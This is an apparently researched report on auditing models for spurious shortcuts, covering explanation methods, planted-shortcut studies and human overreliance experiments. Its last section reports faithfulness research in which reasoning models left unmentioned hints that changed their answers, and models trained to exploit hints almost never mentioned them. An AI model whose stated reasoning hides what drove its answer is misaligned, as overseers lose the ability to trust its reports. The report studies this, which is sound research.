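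Weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. If a separate classifier could not tell from a network's internal activity whether an X-ray had a tag, that would be some evidence that the network ignored tags. Casper and colleagues note that such methods are imperfect. In Liu and Yang's experiment, giving the language model the weights of two small networks barely improved its descriptions of them. But those networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, so querying had already revealed most of what they did.

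Training data can suggest a hypothesis that querying would not. An auditor with the pneumonia records could have noticed that many heart rates were zero and asked what the model did with a normal rate. Two queries, one with a rate of zero and one with a rate of 80, would have exposed the error.

Documentation can show that a model is accurately predicting the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, which predicted future costs instead of medical need. Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score, because the health system had spent less on them than on white patients with comparable illnesses. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.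 An auditor who checked the predictions against actual costs could have found them accurate, but a document naming the target would have given the auditor a reason to also compare patients' health.

DUO, the Dutch agency that handles student grants, gave outside auditors data and documentation for an algorithm after people questioned its fairness. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that the audits revealed the algorithm's discriminatory impact.

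## Do explanations computed after training reveal spurious patterns?

An auditor with no reason to suspect the lender's browser condition could look for a hint in a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method computes after training. If the explanation pointed to the browser, the auditor could confirm the fault with a few dozen paired applications. The five main kinds of method each leave out part of the rule.

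### What each method returns

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one around a single input. LIME is the best-known version. Suppose someone applies it to rule B, which follows the tag, and a tagged chest X-ray. The software divides the image into, say, 50 pieces, makes a thousand copies with random pieces greyed out, and records the model's answer to each copy. It then fits

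g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

where zₖ is 1 if piece k is visible and 0 if it isn't. The answer changes only when the tag disappears, so the piece with the tag gets a weight of about 1 and the others get about 0. This requires only black-box access. But the weights describe one image, and they don't show whether the model responds to the tag's letters, brightness or shape.

Shapley-based attribution uses a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Feature i gets

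φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of the other features. Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have those of a reference applicant. In effect, the software switches from the reference applicant's answers to the real applicant's one at a time, notes how the output changes at each switch, and averages over every possible order.

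Suppose the lender approves someone (output 1), and the reference applicant fails all three conditions (output 0). The output changes only when the last of the three conditions is met, and each condition is last in a third of the orders. Debts, missed payments and the browser therefore get 1/3 each, and the twelve irrelevant answers get 0. An auditor who saw these values would notice the browser. But a model that added a third of a point for each condition would produce the same values, so the values don't show that an applicant has to meet all three.

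A correct explanation can also leave out the browser. If a refused applicant fails only on debts and the reference applicant passes everything, debts get −1 and the browser gets 0.

A gradient map is a heatmap of |∂F/∂xⱼ|, which measures how much the model's score for one answer, F, would change if pixel j became slightly brighter or darker. A related method, relevance propagation, passes the score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score. These heatmaps show where in the image the model responded, but not which feature it responded to there. Delzer and Bender point out that they are especially hard to read when features overlap. For example, a colour cast on a microscope slide covers the same pixels as the tissue.

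Concept activation measures how sensitive a network's answers are to a feature that a person has named. To test for hospital tags, the person collects images with and without them, and the software trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity, h, on the two sets. This gives a direction v in which the activity moves when a tag is present. The sensitivity of answer k to tags is ∇ₕFₖ · v, where Fₖ is the score for k. It is positive if moving h slightly in that direction raises the score. The method scores only the concepts that the person chooses to test.

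Training-example ranking estimates how the model's error on one input would change if a particular training example had counted for more. A common estimate is

−∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The method returns a list of influential training examples. For rule B, a tagged X-ray should bring up other tagged X-rays. Most of those also show the disease, so the person reading the list has to work out which of the two shared features matters.

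### Wolves and horses

Two early successes gave these methods a reputation for exposing shortcuts. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, used it on the classifier mentioned earlier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to show that another classifier identified horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

The horse case is better evidence than the wolf case that explanations can reveal something unexpected. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately chosen training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, so they knew what the explanation should show. Nobody had planted the tag in the horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of images.

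Later studies often found that people struggled to use explanations to spot shortcuts. One possible reason these results conflict with the earlier successes is that those mostly involved shortcuts the researchers already knew or suspected.

### A test with planted shortcuts

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations computed after training reveal spurious patterns. The models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified a dog's breed from a photograph. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

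They confirmed that each model had learned its shortcut by calculating a spurious score:

P(f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here x is an image without the signal and j is the class that the signal marks. If a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

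They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model using three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' explanations of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because it means the faulty model's explanations look normal.
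- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of an image containing the signal. A high value is bad, because a normal model can then appear to use the signal. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of scores across four kinds of gradient map when the signal was a tag.

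| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal explanation | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps usually marked the tag when a model relied on it (first row), but they also marked it when a model ignored it (last row). For the dog photographs, the marks were almost equally strong for both kinds of model, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it.

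Heatmaps of untagged X-rays can't reveal that a model relies on the tag, because a heatmap can only mark what is in the image. Without a tag, the model has to base its answer on something else, such as the bones, and the map highlights that. An engineer who looked only at untagged images could see dozens of sensible maps from a model that would change its answer if a tag were added.

The cause-for-concern figures are less clear than this explanation suggests. For three of the four kinds of map, they were between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps of the spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. That difference would be hard to use, though, because an engineer usually has one model and no version known to be normal to compare it with, and maps from two normal models might also differ.

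The measure also assumes that the engineer sees only images without the signal. Held-out images from the same hospital would often include tags, so the engineer could come across a highlighted tag. But given the false-alarm results, the engineer would still need another test, such as adding and removing the tag, to find out whether it affected the model's prediction.

The maps did much worse with the blurred background. Even when the researchers knew about the blur, the known-signal measure was only 0.13 to 0.35.

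When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur by name, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not reliably distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. The researchers also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

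Training-example ranking revealed the shortcut if someone chose a test image containing the signal and noticed that the top-ranked training images contained it too. The shortcut also increased the share of top-ranked images that belonged to the correct class, so someone who took a high share as a sign of quality would have trusted the faulty model more.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

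Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a smoothed gradient map, concept scores, influential training examples or only the model's predictions. The table gives their median ratings.

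| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led participants to reject the spurious model unless they were warned what kind of fault to look for. Even then, concept activation did so only for visible signals, and no other method, including the gradient map, did so at all.

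The explanations still had some effect on participants who received no warning, whose median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The difference was statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these ratings would not have given a hospital a clear decision. Some of the difference may also be general caution, because participants who saw training examples gave the normal model a 3 as well.

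The study used image networks that are now old, so its figures don't describe current systems. But explaining one input at a time causes the problem with images that lack the signal, regardless of the network's age. Developers can also deliberately build a model whose explanations look harmless while it relies on a feature they want to hide.

### Information that only a classifier can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They first criticised the similarity measures. In a simple test with made-up explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the similarity figures, but it doesn't affect the ratings people gave.

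Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind. It then predicted, from a single explanation, whether a model it hadn't seen relied on the signal. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

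Scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 across heatmaps, training examples and extracted concepts. On one set of shapes, heatmaps scored at least 0.98 even for images without the planted signal from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use.

This result shows that a shortcut can leave traces in explanations of ordinary images, but not that a person could find them. The classifier was trained on 140 models labeled as spurious or not, and all the spurious ones had the same planted signal. An auditor usually has one model and no labels, and couldn't train 70 more models with the same shortcut without already knowing what it was.

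If information counted as knowledge whenever a computer could extract it, the idea of opacity would also be nearly useless, since no network would be opaque to anyone who had its parameters. Cardozo and colleagues tested their classifier only on the kind of planted shortcut it was trained on. Their result would be more useful to auditors if a classifier trained on many planted shortcuts could recognise a new kind.

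### Newer methods that need a suspect

Some recent methods make it easier to test whether a model relies on a pattern that someone already suspects. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a way to test concepts with only black-box access to the model. A person supplies a list of concepts, such as "smiling". A vision-language model, which links images to text, finds images that show each concept, and the software hides the relevant part of each image. The concept's score is the change in the tested model's output.

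On photographs of celebrities, the scores correlated with a reference measurement at 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for concept activation. The reference measurement also came from hiding parts of images, which may favour the new method, although Tokas and colleagues ran a further experiment to address this. The method can't test anything the software can't hide, such as lighting, so it would probably also work poorly for a blurred background.

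Auditors who don't suspect a specific pattern can partly make up for this by testing a long list of candidates. Tokas and colleagues tested 79 everyday objects on ten models that write captions for photographs. In nine of the models, ties were among the 20 objects that most strongly shifted captions towards male words. That is not surprising, but toasters were also among the top 20 in eight models. An auditor could find the toaster effect without suspecting toasters, but only if toasters were on the list.

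In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detectors in one toolkit for medical images. They tested whether attributes named in advance, including sex, age and race, were detectable in the numbers that a network uses to represent each image. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the detectors raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree removed the false alarms.

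On one collection of chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged sex. Excluding the three unreliable detectors, three to five of the remaining ten did. As in the knee X-ray study, even a correct flag doesn't prove that the network uses a patient's sex to diagnose.

### Newer methods that don't

SpRAy doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut in advance, but someone has to interpret the clusters. In their April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tried it on nine versions of five image collections and obtained usable labels for five of the nine. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by eye.

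In one task, every photograph had a watermark, which was usually bolder on pictures of smiling people. SpRAy put 30 photographs of people who weren't smiling in the "bold watermark" group, but only six of them belonged there. In other cases it grouped images by a black bar or the background colour instead of the shortcut the researchers were looking for. Those groups might have given an auditor useful leads, but they could also have distracted from the main fault.

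These conditions were difficult because most collections had only about ten images in their rarest groups. But Delzer and Bender had an advantage because they knew the shortcut while they adjusted the settings. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced their results.

Other methods use a language model to suggest which patterns to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The software keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. This last step resembles the test with paired loan applications, except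 that the language model proposes what to test, so a person doesn't have to think of it as they did with the browser.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa relied on six. One of the patterns most strongly associated with a label was a combination of words such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, but neither model relied on it.

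The method also avoided false alarms on two collections of film reviews. Opinion words are closely associated with the correct answer in these reviews, but they are relevant to the task. The final check tested five patterns in one collection and eight in the other, and confirmed none of them as spurious.

Many of the shortcuts the approach found in the sentence task were already well known. The language model that proposed them may have been trained on text describing them, so finding them is weaker evidence that the approach could find new ones. The approach also can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a simple true-or-false test, such as an author's general style.

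*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) uses a local surrogate to search for shortcuts that audio classifiers have learned. The software silences short segments of a recording and fits a simpler model, the surrogate, to find which segments affect the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models describe the most important segments, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings. The software keeps a description only if at least three of the six models support it.

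The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which one kind of sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. Four learned the shortcut. For example, the one trained on liquid sounds alongside women's speech had a recall (the share of liquid sounds it identified) of 0.85 with the speech and 0.58 without it. The software specifically identified three of the four shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". It described the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned its shortcut, a clock in recordings of dogs, and the software did not list a clock for it.

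The software listed laughter without being prompted, but a person still has to decide whether laughter is a legitimate sign of applause. The list can also be misleading. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, it included "explosion" and "beep". Bolaños and colleagues think the audio-language models mislabeled dense clapping as an explosion and abruptly cut music as a beep. An auditor would have to listen to the recordings to discover this.

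## Do people catch more errors when they can see the rule?

The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were examining it because the researchers had asked them about it. Most people who use a model are thinking about a patient or a loan application, and the model's answer is one piece of information among several. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer from the model overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual definition, which also covers handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. If seeing the rule helps people notice errors, it should reduce overreliance.

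### The apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers varied how they presented the model. It used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula (the "clear" version) or saw only its predictions (the "black box" version). All participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions. The two-feature formula was

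price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee. The models explained 82 percent of the variation in prices but did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the researchers ended the test with two unusual apartments. The first, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula gives $1,190,000. The researchers invented the second, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms.

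In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country. People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

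People who could see the model's formula corrected its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments themselves before they learned about the model. The fourth used only the two-feature model, and half the participants were warned that the three-bathroom apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table shows how much less the groups that saw the formula corrected that apartment's price, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

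| Experiment | People compared | Shortfall in correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: with warning | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

These effects are fairly small. If the estimates were normally distributed, a shortfall of 0.19 to 0.37 would mean that a random person from the black-box group made a larger correction than a random person who could see the rule about 55 to 60 percent of the time. The fourth experiment also included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For that apartment, the warning reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.16, and the remaining difference was not significant.

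The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less conclusive. The clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, although the clear groups ended up further from the real price in the first two experiments. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one.

### What the apartment experiments leave open

The formula was reasonable for most apartments, and participants priced one apartment at a time. The experiments therefore measure how well people catch errors in individual cases during daily use. The researchers did not ask participants whether the formula was fit to deploy.

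The researchers made that kind of judgement themselves. They designed the odd apartments after reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. One could call the missing ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms a rule-level error, since it affects every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In this case, seeing the formula helped the researchers find a fault in it, although it slightly hindered the people who were using it to price apartments.

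Showing people a formula also doesn't guarantee that they can use it. Participants who saw the clear model with all eight terms were the worst of the four groups at predicting what it would do, so it was hardly transparent to them. The participants were also members of the public, and an estate agent might have immediately questioned the model's price for a bathroom.

### Clinicians and biased models

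In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in JAMA that tested people with relevant expertise on a real error in a model's rule. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Without a model, they were right 73.0 percent of the time.

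Each clinician then saw three patients with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, lists three biased models. One always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD whenever the X-ray had been through a certain image filter. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray whenever the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100.

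| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When clinicians used the biased models, the heatmaps improved their accuracy by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

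The heatmaps did contain clues. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs such as low bone density, and in one published example the bright areas were outside the lungs. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed that patient with pneumonia. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to work out what a heatmap means before it can help them.

No group in the trial saw the model's rule. A clinician who read that the model "rates pneumonia as likely in everyone aged 80 or over" would probably have discounted the prediction, but it would be hard to infer that rule from a heatmap with a bright patch over a collarbone. Each clinician also saw the biased model's predictions only three times, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect clinicians from a biased model, but only weak evidence about whether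 readable rules would help.

### More recent medical studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems. Clinicians usually liked the explanations, and 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted the AI's prediction in 86 percent of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

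Most of this research is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and the review rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses. Explanations can therefore also fail to persuade people when the model is right.

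In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. Their average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units alone to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

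In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanation with nonsense by shuffling which features had which effects. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items could pass for a rare but plausible situation. On a score that combined accuracy and confidence, the explanations helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for junior clinicians. These explanations contradicted medical knowledge, so the clinicians could in principle have recognised and ignored them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only eight clinicians and ten cases. It also used faulty explanations of a good model, so it did not test whether good explanations help people find a faulty model's errors.

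### Asking people about the whole model

Far fewer experiments ask people to judge a model's rule than to judge single cases. The blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues came close by asking people whether to deploy a dog-breed model. Liu and Yang had a language model, instead of people, audit whole models.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model with an indefensible rule, which predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the US test for practising law, and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8 percent).

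The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates with the model's predictions, then asked what they thought of the model. One group saw only each candidate's profile and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this, plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of each candidate's scores. All the information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

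The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a concern about race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other groups. Only three people in the study gave a partly correct account of what drove the predictions, and nobody gave a fully correct one.

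This shows that true information about a model can make a terrible rule harder to notice. The researchers never showed anyone the rule, though, and few people would probably have approved it if they had seen it. None of the experiments described here directly tested rule transparency, which would require showing a bad rule to one group, hiding it from another, and asking both whether to deploy the model.

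In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can work out a rule from explanations of single cases. They showed 200 people wiggly curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. Its rule was to label a curve A if one stretch contained an added peak and B if that stretch contained an added valley. A heatmap marked the stretch, with accuracy that varied by group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for 20 new curves and described the pattern they thought it used.

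| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Labels predicted correctly | People who named the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, some people predicted most labels correctly while others stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nearly three-quarters could not name the pattern. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so they could have used the model competently and still misinformed a colleague about its rule. No group received a one-sentence statement of the rule, which would probably have worked better than 20 correct heatmaps.

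### Why more information can hurt

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think their participants suffered from information overload. Someone busy multiplying bathrooms by $350,000 may not notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a one-bedroom apartment. The warning in the fourth experiment supports this explanation, because it added no information about the model and only drew attention to something already on the screen. The poor results for the clear eight-feature model also fit.

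Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, probably contributed as well. Participants with any version of the model overestimated the odd apartments' prices compared with people who had no model. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear two-feature model had also just guessed its prediction, often correctly, so they had two high numbers to anchor on. People with a black box tended to guess too low because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. But the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the clear group still did worse, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation.

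People can also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when a neutral written explanation came with them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. Following a model more often can still be the better choice. The researchers had told those participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so many would have done better by accepting its answers.

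People can misjudge a rule even when they read it carefully. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss twenty biases that could affect readers of if-then rules. One is that people pay too much attention to how often a rule is right and too little to how many cases support it. Even psychologists who know statistics do this. Suppose one lending rule was right for 80 of 100 past borrowers and another for 9 of 10. The second looks better at 90 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent, compared with 71 to 87 percent for the first. A reader with this bias would tend to prefer the rules most likely to be overfitted.

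Another bias is the positive test strategy, which means looking for cases that fit an idea instead of cases that could refute it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and had them propose other sequences to work it out. The rule was just "ascending numbers", but people struggled to discover it, presumably because they kept proposing sequences that fitted their first idea. A loan officer who believes that installing a browser shows good judgement might likewise look up borrowers who installed one and repaid, but never check how many borrowers who didn't install one also repaid. Kliegr and colleagues took these biases from general psychology and say that experiments on machine learning still need to confirm them.

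### What seems to help

Asking people to record their own judgement first is a simple remedy, and when the third apartment experiment did this, the clear groups' disadvantage disappeared. That experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, including a shorter training phase, so the order of the steps may not fully explain the change. A persuasive explanation can still sway people who have already given an answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, was wrong and gave a written explanation, participants without experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those with experience.

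A stricter version hides the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two leading answers to difficult questions adopted its wrong suggestions 61 percent of the time. Participants who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same overreliance. This approach suits tasks that divide into parts, such as diagnosis, where a person can first check whether an X-ray shows fluid.

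Warnings about unusual cases worked well for the apartments, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to issue them. Such a model could flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. It would help much less with the text tag in the earlier X-ray example, because tagged films are common at the first hospital and don't look unusual.

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two designs that reduced acceptance of wrong predictions both made clinicians do more of the thinking. One deliberately added friction, and the other, which its designers called "judicial", gave contrasting explanations instead of a case for a single answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research which found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only when checking is easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A heatmap doesn't meet this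 condition for most clinicians, since they still have to read the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right. Kliegr and colleagues recommend writing rules with counts instead of percentages, because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with "9 out of 10 borrowers" than with "90 percent".

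## What changes when the system is a large language model?

A large language model is a neural network that builds an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, called a token. People can use the same model to assess a loan application, summarise an X-ray report or write software. The same rule covers all these jobs because it maps any text to a probability for every possible next token.

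Nobody can write that rule down briefly. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released openly, has about 70 billion parameters, roughly six million times as many as the loan network described earlier. An engineer could test that network on all 32,768 possible applications, but nobody could test a language model on every possible message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens. The effect of each token also depends on the others, so no list could give each token's effect separately.

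A lender can write conditions into the prompt, such as "refuse if monthly debts exceed 40 percent of income". This instruction is only part of the input, so reading it does not reveal the full rule the model applies. The model's parameters determine whether it follows the instruction and whether anything else in the application, such as the applicant's browser, also affects the decision.

### A reason in words

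Unlike the older classifiers, language models can give a reason for their answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A loan officer who reads "debts are 52 percent of income, which is over the limit" seems to know why the model refused the application.

A large language model can state a reason for its answer, but that reason is also an output, and it can be sensible yet leave out what changed the model's decision. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it accurately reports the factors that influenced the answer.

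To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that an explanation was complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the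 hints more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

Those two models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 openly released reasoning models, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the hints that changed their answers, and larger models were not reliably better. The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
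|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the gap may reflect more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. The standard can make a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, two methods of judging the responses gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. These figures are therefore better used to compare models within one study than as measures of a model's true rate of faithfulness.

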